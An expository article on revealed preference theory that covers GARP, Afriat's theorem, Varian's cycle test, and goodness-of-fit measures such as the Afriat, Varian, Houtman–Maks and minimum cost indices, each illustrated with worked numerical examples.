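# Revealed-preference measures of how far choices fall short of optimality

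## Consistent choice when the utility function is unknown

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer what an agent wants from what it chooses. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to study consumers. If someone buys one basket of goods when another cost no more, that is evidence that they like the first at least as much. Later economists used the same reasoning to grade decisions, by estimating how far a record of purchases is from any that a perfect optimizer could have produced.

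A choice is optimal only relative to a utility function, which assigns each bundle of goods a number that is higher for bundles the agent likes better. An observer who knew this function could measure a mistake by subtracting the utility of what the agent bought from the highest utility it could have afforded. Usually the observer knows only prices and purchases. A shopper who spends the whole budget on bread may be making a mistake or may just like bread. The observer can't tell which from one purchase, because any single purchase is optimal under some utility function. Mistakes can be detected only when several choices are inconsistent with one another.

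So economists ask the weaker question of whether any utility function would make all of these choices optimal at once. Without a restriction, the answer is always yes. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in their survey of the field, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, that a constant function, under which the agent is indifferent among all bundles, fits every possible record. The usual remedy is to admit only well-behaved utility functions, which are continuous and increase when the agent gets more goods. This small restriction is enough to make the answer no for some records.

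### Revealed preference relations

A data set is a finite list of observations. Observation t consists of a price vector p_t and the bundle x_t that the agent bought at those prices. At those prices, a bundle x costs p_t·x (price times quantity, summed over goods), and the budget at t contains every bundle that costs no more than p_t·x_t, the amount the agent spent. A utility function rationalizes the data set if, at every observation, the chosen bundle has at least as much utility as every other bundle in the budget.

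A chosen bundle x_t is directly revealed preferred to a bundle x if x cost no more at the prices p_t, that is, if p_t·x ≤ p_t·x_t. It is strictly revealed preferred if x cost less. One bundle is indirectly revealed preferred to another if a chain of direct comparisons leads from the first to the second. For example, if x_1 is directly revealed preferred to x_2, and x_2 to x_3, then x_1 is indirectly revealed preferred to x_3, even if the agent could not afford x_3 when buying x_1.

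From here on, the running example is a data set with two goods and two observations. At prices (0.5, 1) the agent buys x1 = (0.4, 0.8), and at prices (1, 0.5) it buys x2 = (1, 0).

| Observation | Cost of x1 | Cost of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices (0.5, 1), agent buys x1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Prices (1, 0.5), agent buys x2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The agent spends 1 each time, so the other two costs are also shares of the budget. At the first prices x2 costs 0.5, so the agent could have bought x2 plus a third of a unit of each good and still spent exactly 1. Any well-behaved utility function ranks that larger bundle above x2. Since the agent chose x1 when the larger bundle was affordable, a function that rationalizes the choice must rank x1 at least as high as the larger bundle, and therefore strictly above x2. At the second prices x1 costs 0.8, so by the same argument a function that rationalizes the second choice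 must rank x2 strictly above x1.

The two comparisons form a cycle from x1 to x2 and back to x1, and no utility function can give each bundle a higher number than the other. On a graph, the two budget lines cross at two-thirds of a unit of each good, and each bundle lies on the part of its own line that is inside the other budget. Both times, the agent bought so much of the more expensive good that the bundle it chose on the other occasion would have cost less than its full budget.

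### The weak, strong and generalized axioms

Economists have written the ban on such loops in several ways. Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, in *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, set out the three standard versions together:

- The weak axiom (WARP): if x_t is directly revealed preferred to a different bundle x_s, then x_t costs strictly more than x_s at the prices of observation s.
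- The strong axiom (SARP): the same must hold if x_t is revealed preferred to x_s directly or through a chain.
- The generalized axiom (GARP): chains count here too, but ties are allowed, so at the prices of observation s the bundle x_t need only cost as much as x_s or more.

GARP rules out any revealed preference cycle, which is a closed chain of comparisons with at least one strict link. The running example violates all three axioms. Two other small examples satisfy some of the axioms and violate others.

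Suppose tea and coffee both cost 1, and an agent buys one cup of tea on Monday and one cup of coffee on Tuesday. Each cup is directly revealed preferred to the other, so the choices violate both the weak and strong axioms (WARP and SARP). But the agent may be indifferent between the two, which is consistent with maximizing utility. The choices satisfy GARP because neither cup is strictly revealed preferred to the other. SARP tests a narrower theory, in which every budget has exactly one best bundle.

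In an example of the opposite case, an agent shops three times and buys one kilo of a single good each time. The entries are prices per kilo.

| Trip | Apples | Flour | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, agent buys apples | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, agent buys flour | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, agent buys rice | 1 | 3 | 2 |

An agent's choices reveal a preference for apples over flour on the first trip, flour over rice on the second, and rice over apples on the third. WARP holds because no two choices contradict each other directly. When the agent bought flour, for instance, the apples cost too much. SARP and GARP fail because the three comparisons form a cycle. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) describe such consumers, who satisfy WARP without maximizing any single utility function, by giving them a separate "local" utility function for each pairwise choice.

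The example would not work with only two goods. Dziewulski and colleagues report that, with two goods, GARP is equivalent to the version of the weak axiom that permits ties, as GARP does. (Papers differ on which version they call WARP.) Many experiments offer only two goods, so checking for contradictory pairs of choices is a full test of GARP in those experiments. With three or more goods, this check can miss longer cycles.

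### Afriat's theorem

According to Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, Samuelson believed that his weak axiom was enough to recover a utility function from behavior. Hendrik Houthakker supplied the missing condition in 1950 with the strong axiom. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, both men assumed that an observer could see the consumer's entire demand function, meaning what the consumer would buy at all possible prices and incomes. No real record contains that much information. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, published in a journal in 1967, began instead from a finite list of purchases. Sydney Afriat called his condition cyclical consistency. Hal Varian renamed it GARP in 1982 and gave a practical procedure for checking it.

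By Afriat's theorem, the following four statements are equivalent for any data set:

1. Some well-behaved utility function rationalizes the data set.
2. The data set satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers u_t and strictly positive numbers λ_t, one of each per observation, such that for all observations s and t, u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).
4. Some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalizes the data set.

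It is easy to show that optimizers satisfy GARP. Utility can never rise along a chain of comparisons, so if the chain returned to its start with a strict drop somewhere, the starting bundle would have to be better than itself. Surprisingly, the converse also holds. If purchases satisfy GARP, a suitable utility function exists, so no further test of the same purchases could reject utility maximization.

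In the inequalities in the third statement, known as the Afriat inequalities, u_t can be read as the utility of the bundle x_t and λ_t as the marginal utility of income, the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought at observation t. Demuynck and Hjertstrand derive the inequalities in two steps. If a utility function is concave, so that additional goods bring diminishing gains, then moving from x_t to x_s can raise utility by no more than the slope of the function at x_t multiplied by the change in quantities. At an optimum (leaving aside bundles that lack some good altogether), the slope in the direction of each good equals λ_t times that good's price. Substituting these slopes into the limit on the utility gain gives the inequality.

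The inequalities have no solution in the running example. The first observation requires u_2 − u_1 ≤ −0.5λ_1, because x2 cost 0.5 less than x1 at that observation's prices. The second requires u_1 − u_2 ≤ −0.2λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.5λ_1 − 0.2λ_2, which is impossible when both multipliers are positive.

Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat’s Theorem and Samuelson’s ‘Eternal Darkness’*, work through a data set that does have a solution. Its three observations, here labelled a, b and c, come with these numbers:

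| Observation | Prices | Bundle | Spending | u | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 6 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| b | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| c | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 0 | 1/2 |

One way to find such numbers is the induction that Fostel and colleagues present for simple cases. If GARP holds and no costs tie, at least one observation has a bundle that is not revealed preferred to any other. Otherwise one could follow the comparisons forever and, because the list is finite, run into a cycle. One then sets that observation aside, solves the problem for the rest, and puts it back with a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities based on the other observations' prices. Every other bundle was too expensive at its own prices, so a large enough multiplier λ for this observation satisfies the remaining inequalities. In the table, c is the observation to set aside. Given the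 numbers for a and b, its utility can be at most 0, and with utility 0 its multiplier must be at least 1/2. This argument fails when costs tie, because increasing the multiplier has no effect if the cost difference is zero. Fostel and colleagues handle ties with a more careful induction that still adds one observation at a time.

The multipliers λ cannot all be equal here, even though the data satisfy GARP. At b's prices, c's bundle costs 2 less than b's, while at c's prices, b's bundle costs only 1 more than c's. With equal λ's, adding the two inequalities that link b and c would therefore give a contradiction. Weighting the first difference by 1/4 and the second by 1/2 makes them cancel.

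### From numbers to a concave utility function

Given a solution, Afriat's construction of the utility function takes one line:

U(x) = the smallest, over all observations t, of u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t).

Each observation contributes an upward-sloping plane, and the function's value at each point is the height of the lowest plane there. For the data of Polisson and Renou, U(g, h) is the smallest of g/8 + h/4, g/2 + h/2 − 3/2, and g + h/2 − 5/2, where g and h are the quantities of the two goods. At a's bundle (4, 1), the three expressions equal 3/4, 1 and 2, so the utility is 3/4, as in the table.

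This function rationalizes the data. The Afriat inequalities guarantee that the plane from observation t is the lowest at x_t, so U(x_t) = u_t. Any bundle the agent could have afforded at t costs no more than x_t, so that plane gives it a value of at most u_t. U is the minimum of the planes and can be no higher, so the chosen bundle is at least as good as everything in its budget. U is also continuous, increasing and concave, because it is the minimum of finitely many planes with those properties.

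Even if an agent's true utility function is well-behaved but nowhere near concave, the agent's purchases satisfy GARP, so the construction delivers a concave function that explains them just as well. Concavity therefore adds no testable content when budgets are linear, because a data set that rules out every concave function also rules out every well-behaved one. Where an indifference curve (a line joining bundles of equal utility) has a dent, a buyer facing a straight budget line does better to one side of it, and so never buys there. Samuelson wrote in 1950 that such points are "shrouded in eternal darkness."

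Polisson and Renou attribute the result to the freedom to choose the utility numbers. The purchases constrain only the ranking of bundles, so the gaps between utility levels can be chosen freely. Their construction makes each step up the ranking smaller than the last; in the example, the levels are 0, 1/2 and 3/4. Concavity can become testable when the gaps are not free, and they cite expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs the utility of each outcome by its probability, as one such case. Curved budget constraints can also reveal departures from concavity that straight ones would hide.

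If choices satisfy GARP, some utility function fits them, and usually a great many do, so the constructed function may not describe the agent's actual preferences. Fostel and colleagues warn against assuming that it does, and give the extreme case in which the agent could not afford any of the other chosen bundles at any observation. The Afriat inequalities then have solutions that rank the bundles in any order.

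The theorem also assumes that goods are divisible. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of an agent who buys one unit of good 1 at prices (3, 2) and one unit of good 2 at prices (2, 3), choosing the more expensive good both times. These choices violate GARP. But if the shop sells only whole units, the agent could not have spent the money saved by buying the cheaper good, and a utility function that just counts units explains both purchases. This problem does not arise if the agent can spend the leftover money on at least one divisible good, even one that the observer never sees.

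### Checking GARP by computer

Testing GARP by listing every possible cycle is hopeless for a long data set, because the number of candidates grows exponentially. Varian's procedure avoids the list. In the description by Talla Nobibon and colleagues it runs as follows for n observations:

1. Make an n-by-n table and enter 1 in row i, column j if x_i is directly revealed preferred to x_j, and 0 otherwise.
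2. Extend the table to indirect comparisons. Take each observation k in turn, and wherever i leads to k and k leads to j, enter 1 for i and j. Mathematicians call the finished table the transitive closure of the original.
3. Look for a pair in which the extended table has a 1 in row i, column j, although x_i costs strictly less than x_j at the prices of observation j. The data set satisfies GARP if and only if there is no such pair.

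For the three shopping trips, the original table records apples over flour, flour over rice, and rice over apples. Extending the table adds apples over rice, among other preferences. The search then finds a violation, because the agent bought rice for 2 on a trip when apples cost 1.

The extension step takes time proportional to the cube of n, or about 125,000 elementary operations for 50 observations. Talla Nobibon and colleagues found a method that takes time proportional to only the square of n. It puts two observations in the same group when chains of comparisons lead from each to the other, and GARP fails exactly when a strict comparison connects two members of the same group. They also proved that any algorithm needs at least time proportional to n log n.

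### Why a yes-or-no verdict is too coarse

The exact test is quick to compute and complete, but it has only two outcomes, pass and fail. If ninety-nine of a shopper's hundred purchases fit a single utility function and the hundredth closes a cycle, the shopper fails, just like someone whose purchases contradict one another throughout. The size of the violation doesn't affect the result either. In the running example, the agent passed over x2 when it cost half the budget, but the result would have been the same if x2 had cost 99 percent of the budget.

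Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, note that both field and experimental data often fail the test in its exact form. They also show that a tiny change in the data can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose an agent buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending 12 each time. At the first prices (2, 5) costs only 9, and at the second prices (4, 4) costs exactly 12, so the two comparisons form a cycle and GARP fails. If the agent instead buys roughly (3.9997, 4.0007) at the first prices, the bundle still costs 12. At the second prices it costs 12.001, slightly more than the agent spent, so the data set passes. A thousandth of a unit of money is too small a difference to justify calling one of these agents rational and the other irrational.

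Passing GARP can be equally uninformative, since even an agent choosing at random will often satisfy it when budgets barely overlap. Some uses also need a graded measure. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using GARP to check the choices of language models, both in evaluation and as a penalty during training, and argues that a continuous measure of departure from GARP would suit these uses better than a binary condition. The oldest such measure is Afriat's index, which is calculated by shrinking every budget by the same share until the cycles disappear.

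## Afriat's efficiency index: shrinking every budget by the same share

Afriat introduced the index in 1972 to study firms and applied it to consumers a year later. He disregarded small savings, counting a choice as evidence only if the rejected bundle would have cost at most, say, 90 percent of what the agent spent. Fewer comparisons meet this stricter standard, so some cycles lose a link and disappear. The index measures how strict the standard has to be to eliminate every cycle.

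For an efficiency level e between 0 and 1, a chosen bundle x_t is directly revealed preferred to a bundle x if p_t·x ≤ e p_t·x_t, and strictly so if the inequality is strict. This is equivalent to multiplying every budget by e before making comparisons, while leaving the chosen bundles unchanged. The data set satisfies e-GARP if no cycle of these comparisons contains a strict one. At e = 1 this is ordinary GARP. Lowering e can only remove comparisons, so, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a data set that satisfies e-GARP at one level also satisfies it at every lower level. The Afriat index is the resulting threshold, defined as the supremum (least upper bound) of the levels at which e-GARP holds. Some authors, including Chen and colleagues, report one minus this number, so that 0 is the best score.

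In the running example, x2 cost 0.5 when the agent spent 1 on x1, and x1 cost 0.8 when the agent spent 1 on x2.

| Level e | x1 over x2 | x2 over x1 | Cycle with a strict link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | strict | strict | yes |
| 0.9 | strict | strict | yes |
| 0.8 | strict | tie | yes |
| 0.79 | strict | no comparison | no |

The index is 0.8. At exactly 0.8 the tie still closes the cycle, so e-GARP fails there but holds at every lower level. The index must therefore be defined as a supremum. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, notes that the usual wording, "the largest e", is not strictly a definition because a largest e may not exist.

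In general, a cycle breaks at its weakest link, which is the comparison in which the rejected bundle cost the largest share of the budget. If a data set has one cycle, that share is the index. If it has several, the index is the smallest of their weakest-link shares, because every cycle has to go. On the three shopping trips with apples, flour and rice, each rejected good in the cycle cost half of what the agent paid, so the index is 0.5. (If the weakest link is a tie at full budget, the index is 1 even though GARP fails.)

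### Calculating the index

Economists usually find the index by binary search. They guess a level, multiply each observation's spending by it, and run Varian's check for cycles. The index is at least the guess if the data pass and at most the guess if they fail. In the running example, the data pass at 0.5 and 0.75, fail at 0.875 and 0.8125, and pass at 0.78125, so after five checks the index is known to lie between 0.78125 and 0.8125. Each further check halves the interval, and twenty in all would locate the index to within a millionth.

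Chen and colleagues show how to compute the index exactly. For any two observations t and s, the ratio p_t·x_s / p_t·x_t is the cost of bundle x_s at prices p_t, as a share of what the agent spent on x_t. As e falls, the set of strict comparisons changes only when e reaches one of these ratios, so the index must be one of them. With T observations, there are at most T² ratios to check. The index is the largest ratio no greater than 1 at which no cycle consists entirely of strict comparisons.

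For the running example, the list is 0.5, 0.8 and 1. At 1, both comparisons are strict and form a cycle. At 0.8, the comparison of x2 with x1 is a tie, which doesn't count, so there is no cycle and the index is exactly 0.8.

Ignoring ties matters here. If we checked e-GARP itself at the listed ratios, the data would fail at 1, fail at 0.8 because of the tie, and pass at 0.5, so we would report 0.5. But the tie disappears at any e below 0.8, so it does not affect the supremum.

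Fifty observations give at most 2,500 ratios. Because passing at one level implies passing at every lower one, a binary search through the sorted list needs only about twelve checks. *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, also gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm. Some rival measures are much harder to compute, and in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, Polisson and Quah (2024) think this is the main reason Afriat's is the most common in applied work. Echenique found at least 70 empirical papers that used it, most of them recent.

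### The relaxed form of Afriat's theorem

A version of Afriat's theorem holds at every efficiency level e above 0. A data set satisfies e-GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function ranks each chosen bundle at or above every bundle that cost at most a share e of the budget. In symbols, U(x_t) ≥ U(x) whenever p_t·x ≤ e p_t·x_t.

The proof that Polisson and Quah give follows the original closely. They place e in the Afriat inequalities, which become

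u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t·(x_s − e x_t).

These inequalities have a solution exactly when e-GARP holds. The running example had no solution at e = 1. At e = 0.75, the first observation requires u_2 − u_1 ≤ −0.25λ_1 and the second requires u_1 − u_2 ≤ 0.05λ_2. Both can hold because the right-hand side of the second is now positive. One solution is u_1 = 0.25, u_2 = 0, λ_1 = 1 and λ_2 = 5. At e = 0.8, the second inequality would become u_1 − u_2 ≤ 0, but the first would still require u_1 > u_2, so there would again be no solution.

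The construction of the utility function also carries over. With g and h again standing for the quantities of the two goods, it gives:

U(g, h) = the smaller of 0.5g + h − 0.5 and 5g + 2.5h − 3.75.

This gives x1 a utility of 0.25 and x2 a utility of 0. Any bundle that costs at most 0.75 at the first prices makes the first expression 0.25 or less, so its utility is no higher than x1's. Any bundle that costs at most 0.75 at the second prices makes the second expression 0 or less, so its utility is no higher than x2's.

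The function explains the choices only in part, because bundles that cost between 75 and 100 percent of the budget may be better than the chosen one. For example, at the first prices the agent could have spent its full budget on 0.5 of the first good and 0.75 of the second, for a utility of 0.5, twice that of x1.

### Spending more than the utility target requires

The theorem compares the chosen bundle with others that the agent could have bought for less. Polisson and Quah instead ask how little the agent could have spent and still been as well off. They treat the utility of the chosen bundle, U(x_t), as the agent's target on that occasion. The agent is fully cost-efficient if no cheaper bundle reaches the target, and cost-efficient at level e if no bundle that reaches it costs less than e times what the agent spent.

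For a well-behaved utility function, the two conditions are equivalent. If some bundle reached the target for less than the share e of the budget, adding a little of every good would make it strictly better than x_t while keeping its cost within that share. This would break the first condition. Conversely, if a bundle costing no more than the share e were strictly better than x_t, taking a little away would bring its cost below that share and, since U is continuous, still leave it better than x_t. This would break the second condition. The Afriat index is therefore also the supremum of the levels at which some well-behaved utility function makes every purchase cost-efficient.

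The formula in *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) expresses Afriat's index as a measure of waste. For a given utility function, the waste in each purchase is the share of the money spent that the agent could have saved without losing utility. One minus the index is the waste in the worst purchase, under the utility function that makes this as small as possible.

The running example has only two cases. If a utility function ranks x1 at least as high as x2, the agent wasted at least 20 percent of its spending on the second purchase, because it paid 1 for x2 when x1 cost 0.8. If the function ranks x2 higher, the agent wasted at least 50 percent on the first purchase, because it paid 1 for x1 when x2 cost 0.5. So under any utility function the larger of the two wastes is at least 20 percent, and some functions that rank x1 at least as high as x2 bring it as close to 20 percent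 as one likes.

Polisson and Quah argue that it is reasonable to expect cost efficiency of real shoppers. A researcher with supermarket records sees only part of what a household buys. The household can spend whatever it saves on groceries on something else, so if it is rational, it should reach its grocery targets cheaply. For laboratory experiments, where the experimenter sets each round's budget, they explain that if a participant's choices are fully consistent, some utility function exists under which a smaller budget in any one round would have made the participant strictly worse off. If the score is 0.9, then for any utility function the participant might have, the experimenter could have withheld almost 10 percent of the budget in at least one round and the participant could still have done as well.

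Each target applies to a particular occasion. Suppose an agent buys (1, 1) when both goods cost 1 and (2, 2) when both cost 2, spending 2 and then 8. It would have spent 8 in total instead of 10 if it had bought the large bundle at the low prices and the small one at the high prices. Yet the choices satisfy GARP and the index is 1. Polisson and Quah suggest that the second occasion might be a festival, when the household wants more food even though food is expensive. The index allows the agent to want different amounts at different times, and measures only whether it paid too much for what it got each time.

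### Does a score of 0.8 mean that the agent wasted 20% of its income?

Applied papers often report a score of 0.8 as meaning that the agent wasted 20 percent of its budget. Echenique argues that the index's definition doesn't support this reading. Spending is wasteful only if the agent could have achieved the same result for less. For a firm, an observer can see how much it produced and ask whether cheaper inputs would have produced as much. Consumption has no visible output, a difference that Afriat himself noted in 1972. The result also can't simply be the utility that the agent was maximizing, because no utility function is compatible with all of its choices.

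Perhaps the result is the bundles themselves, and the waste is what the agent could have saved by buying the same bundles at better times. Echenique tests this reading on the example. The agent spent 2 in total. Buying both bundles at the second prices would have cost 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, a saving of 0.2, which seems to fit a score of 0.8. But the agent could just as well have bought each bundle at the other one's prices for 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, saving 0.7, or 35 percent of its total spending.

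Even the apparent fit in the first rearrangement is misleading, because 0.2 is 20 percent of one budget but only 10 percent of the total. The agent in the festival example could have saved a fifth of its spending by rearranging its purchases, yet it gets a perfect score of 1. The index therefore doesn't measure the money that better timing would have saved.

Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the index, and the mathematics is not in dispute. Echenique recommends that applied papers adopt their wording. Both sides accept a narrower claim than the popular one: if the score is 0.8, then for every well-behaved utility function and every share below 20 percent, the agent could have saved that share on at least one purchase and been just as well off.

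This differs from "wasted 20 percent of its income" in ways that can matter a lot. First, the guarantee covers only a single purchase. Suppose an agent makes the first purchase of the running example 99 times and the second purchase once. The cycle is the same, so the score is still 0.8. But under some utility functions, the 99 purchases are perfectly efficient and the other one wastes barely more than 0.2 out of a total of 100, or about 0.2 percent of the agent's spending.

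The 20 percent is also a minimum over utility functions, and the agent may have wasted much more under its actual one. Suppose its utility is 0.5g + h. The first purchase is then optimal. The second purchase, one unit of the first good, gives a utility of 0.5. Half a unit of the second good would have given the same utility for 0.25, so the agent wasted 75 percent of its budget on that occasion, although the score is still 0.8. A low score therefore proves that the agent made a mistake of some size whatever its preferences, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how large the mistakes were.

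Nor does the score indicate which purchase was the mistake, since that depends on which bundle the agent likes better.

Echenique also complains that nobody can say whether a score of 0.8 is good or bad. Varian proposed 0.95 as a cutoff for "sentimental reasons", borrowing a number familiar from tests of statistical significance, and conceded that it had no real basis. Interpreting the index as a cost gives a score a definite meaning in money, but does not establish how much a person can overspend and still be called rational.

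### Bundles the agent cannot tell apart

Dziewulski (2018), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, derives the same number from a theory of perception. According to the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, people notice a change in a light or a sound only if it is large enough relative to the starting level. Dziewulski assumes that something similar holds for bundles of goods. His agent has a true utility function but recognizes one bundle as better than another only if its utility is higher by more than some threshold. If the difference is smaller, the agent may choose either bundle.

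Indifference of this kind isn't transitive. An agent who notices only differences of 10 percent or more can't tell 100 grams of rice from 108, or 108 from 116, but can tell 100 from 116. Under ordinary utility maximization, indifference is always transitive.

Dziewulski uses a number λ greater than 1 to describe how well an agent can tell bundles apart. The agent is sure to notice an improvement if every quantity in a bundle grows by a factor of λ or more. The just-noticeable difference is the infimum of the values of λ that can account for the data, and Dziewulski proves that the Afriat index is one divided by this difference. A score of 0.8 therefore gives a just-noticeable difference of 1/0.8 = 1.25, which means the agent may fail to notice when a bundle grows by less than 25%.

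In the running example, x1 cost 0.8 at the second prices, so the agent could have bought x1 enlarged by a quarter, (0.5, 1), for exactly its budget of 1. If λ were 1.2, the agent could have afforded an enlarged x1 that it would have recognized as better than x1. It chose x2 instead, so x2 must truly be better than x1. But at the first prices the agent could have afforded x2 doubled, so by the same reasoning x1 must truly be better than x2, a contradiction. If λ is above 1.25, any enlargement of x1 that the agent was sure to notice would have been too expensive at the second prices. We then can't infer the true ranking from its choice of x2, so the contradiction disappears.

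This explanation has some weak spots as psychology. The definition of λ concerns larger and smaller versions of the same bundle, yet to explain the example the agent must fail to see that x1 is better than x2. These bundles are not much alike, since one is a mixture of both goods and the other contains only the first. Their utilities have to be close, but nobody observes utility. Dziewulski is also careful about the link with the Weber–Fechner law, which describes how often people judge correctly over many trials, whereas his model has a fixed cutoff. He therefore treats λ as an upper bound on the agent's insensitivity.

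Dziewulski (2022), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, shows that satisficing, in which an agent settles for a good-enough option because looking further has some hidden cost, provides another foundation for the index. An agent with poor perception may therefore get the same score as one who perceives well but settles for a good-enough option.

The conversion lets us judge whether the required lapses are believable. Dziewulski applied it to an experiment by Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman, in which 1,182 Dutch adults each divided 25 budgets between two risky assets. For the median participant, he had to assume that increases in a bundle's size smaller than 7.5 percent could go unnoticed. A minority with very inconsistent choices raised the mean to 18 percent. But a single threshold for all 25 choices has to be large enough for the worst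 of them. When Dziewulski let the threshold vary between choices, the median participant's average threshold was only 0.5 percent.

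## Measures that assign the inconsistency to particular choices

When every budget gets the same cut, the worst cycle determines the score, however many purchases are involved in cycles. In the last section, an agent who made the first purchase of the running example 99 times and the second once scored 0.8 on Afriat's index. An agent who makes each purchase fifty times also scores 0.8, although half of the purchases conflict with the other half. In *Goodness of Fit in Optimizing Consumer’s Model*, Alcantud, Matos and Palmero (2010) consider the index's main drawback to be that it does not identify which observations cause the inconsistency.

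Several other measures locate the inconsistency more precisely. Economists can cut each budget by a different amount, discard whole purchases, or ignore individual comparisons between bundles.

### The Varian index: a separate cut for each budget

In 1990 Varian proposed giving each observation t its own efficiency level e_t between 0 and 1. GARP at the levels e_1, …, e_n is e-GARP with each budget multiplied by its own e_t instead of a common e. *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences* (Halevy, Persitz and Zrill, 2018) proves that the relaxed form of Afriat's theorem still holds with e_t in place of e.

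If all the levels are 0, no strict comparison is left, so there is always some list of levels at which GARP holds. The Varian index is the infimum of the total cut, (1 − e_1) + … + (1 − e_n), over all such lists. Many authors divide by n and report the average cut.

In the running example, cutting either budget can break the cycle. The first budget must shrink to just under 0.5 of its original size to exclude x2, but the second only to just under 0.8 to exclude x1. The levels that minimize the total cut are therefore 1 and 0.8, which give a total cut of 0.2 and an average of 0.1. If the agent makes the first purchase 99 times and the second once, the total is still 0.2 but the average falls to 0.002. If it makes each purchase fifty times, fifty budgets need a 20 percent cut and the average returns to 0.1.

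Like Afriat's index, the Varian index can be interpreted as a measure of waste, but it covers all purchases, not only the worst one. Halevy and colleagues prove that it is the smallest total (or average) waste that any well-behaved utility function can give.

The levels 1 and 0.8 place all of the waste in the second purchase. This explanation of the data assumes the least waste, but the actual mistake may have been in the first purchase. Suppose the agent's utility is g + 0.5h, where g and h are the quantities of the two goods. Then the second purchase was optimal. The first gave a utility of 0.8, which the agent could have had by spending 0.4 on 0.8 units of the first good, so it wasted 60 percent of its budget.

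### Adding up the cuts

When each observation has its own cut, the analyst must choose how to combine the cuts into one number. Halevy and colleagues compare measures on a pattern in which one purchase conflicts with each of two others, which do not conflict with each other. In the following example of that pattern, the agent buys one kilo of a single good on each shopping trip. The entries are prices per kilo.

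| Trip | Apples | Flour | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, agent buys apples | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 2, agent buys flour | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| 3, agent buys rice | 8 | 20 | 10 |

Apples and flour form one cycle, and apples and rice form another. Cutting the first budget by 30 percent breaks both cycles. Cutting the other two budgets by 20 percent each also breaks both.

| Cuts | Average | Root mean square | Largest |
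|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 by 30% | 0.100 | 0.173 | 0.3 |
| Trips 2 and 3 by 20% each | 0.133 | 0.163 | 0.2 |

An economist who averages the cuts will conclude that the apples were the mistake, but one who averages their squares, which penalizes large cuts more heavily, will conclude that it was the flour and the rice. Varian suggested a formula based on squares. Alcantud and colleagues warn that the choice of formula can change the conclusion when comparing two sets of efficiency levels. Revealed preference theory offers no reason to prefer one formula.

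If the Varian index is defined as the largest cut made to any budget, allowing a different cut for each budget gives the same result as cutting all budgets equally. When no budget needs a cut of more than 20 percent, cutting all of them by 20 percent also removes every cycle, because additional cuts never create one. Halevy and colleagues show that this version of the index always equals one minus Afriat's index.

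The ranking of households can also depend on whether waste is measured as a percentage of spending or in dollars. A household that spends $1,000 a month and wastes 2 percent loses $20, while one that spends $200 and wastes 5 percent loses $10, so the first wastes more money but a smaller share of its spending. Economists often study whether education or income is correlated with consistent choice, and *Measuring Rationality* (Allen and Rehbeck, 2019) found that these correlations can change sign when the unit changes from percentages to dollars. The problem was smaller in experimental data, probably because participants usually have similar budgets.

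### The Houtman–Maks index: discarding whole purchases

In 1985, Houtman and Maks proposed a simpler measure, the size of the largest set of observations that satisfies GARP, reported as a number or as a share of the data set. In the running example, the two purchases together violate GARP but either one alone satisfies it, so the index is one of two, or 0.5. For the shopping trips above it is two of three, because dropping the purchase of apples leaves no cycle. For the agent with 99 purchases of one kind and one of the other, it is 0.99.

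Halevy and colleagues treat this as a special case of Varian's approach in which each efficiency level must be either 0 or 1, so each purchase counts either in full or not at all.

*Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data* (Dean and Martin, 2011) lists two advantages of the index. It needs no prices, so it applies to any kind of choice, such as picking a dish from a menu. It is also robust to a few errors, since one slip in a hundred choices can lower the score by at most a hundredth, however bad the slip.

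Its weakness is that it counts a trivial inconsistency as much as a serious one. Dean and Martin illustrate this with two consumers, A and B, who each have 10 to spend on two goods. When the prices are (2, 2), A buys (1, 4) and B buys (2, 3). When they are (3, 1), both buy (3, 1).

| | Cost of the (3, 1) bundle at prices (2, 2) | Cost of the other bundle at prices (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer A | 8 | 7 |
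| Consumer B | 8 | 9 |

Both consumers make inconsistent choices and have a Houtman–Maks index of 1/2, but making A's choices consistent requires ignoring a saving of 2, compared with a saving of 1 for B.

### The minimum cost index: canceling comparisons

Dean and Martin's own measure takes these amounts into account. If an agent bought x_t when x_s was available for less, they define the strength of that comparison as the money the agent would have saved by buying x_s, p_t·x_t − p_t·x_s. Among the sets of comparisons whose removal leaves no cycle, they find the one with the lowest total strength and divide that total by the agent's total spending. Dean and Martin (2016) call this the minimum cost index in the published version of their work, *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*, and stress that it responds to both the number and the severity of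 the violations.

The index is 2/20 = 0.1 for consumer A and 1/20 = 0.05 for consumer B. In the running example, removing the comparison of x1 with x2 costs 0.5, and removing the comparison of x2 with x1 costs 0.2. Dividing the smaller cost by the agent's total spending of 2 gives an index of 0.1.

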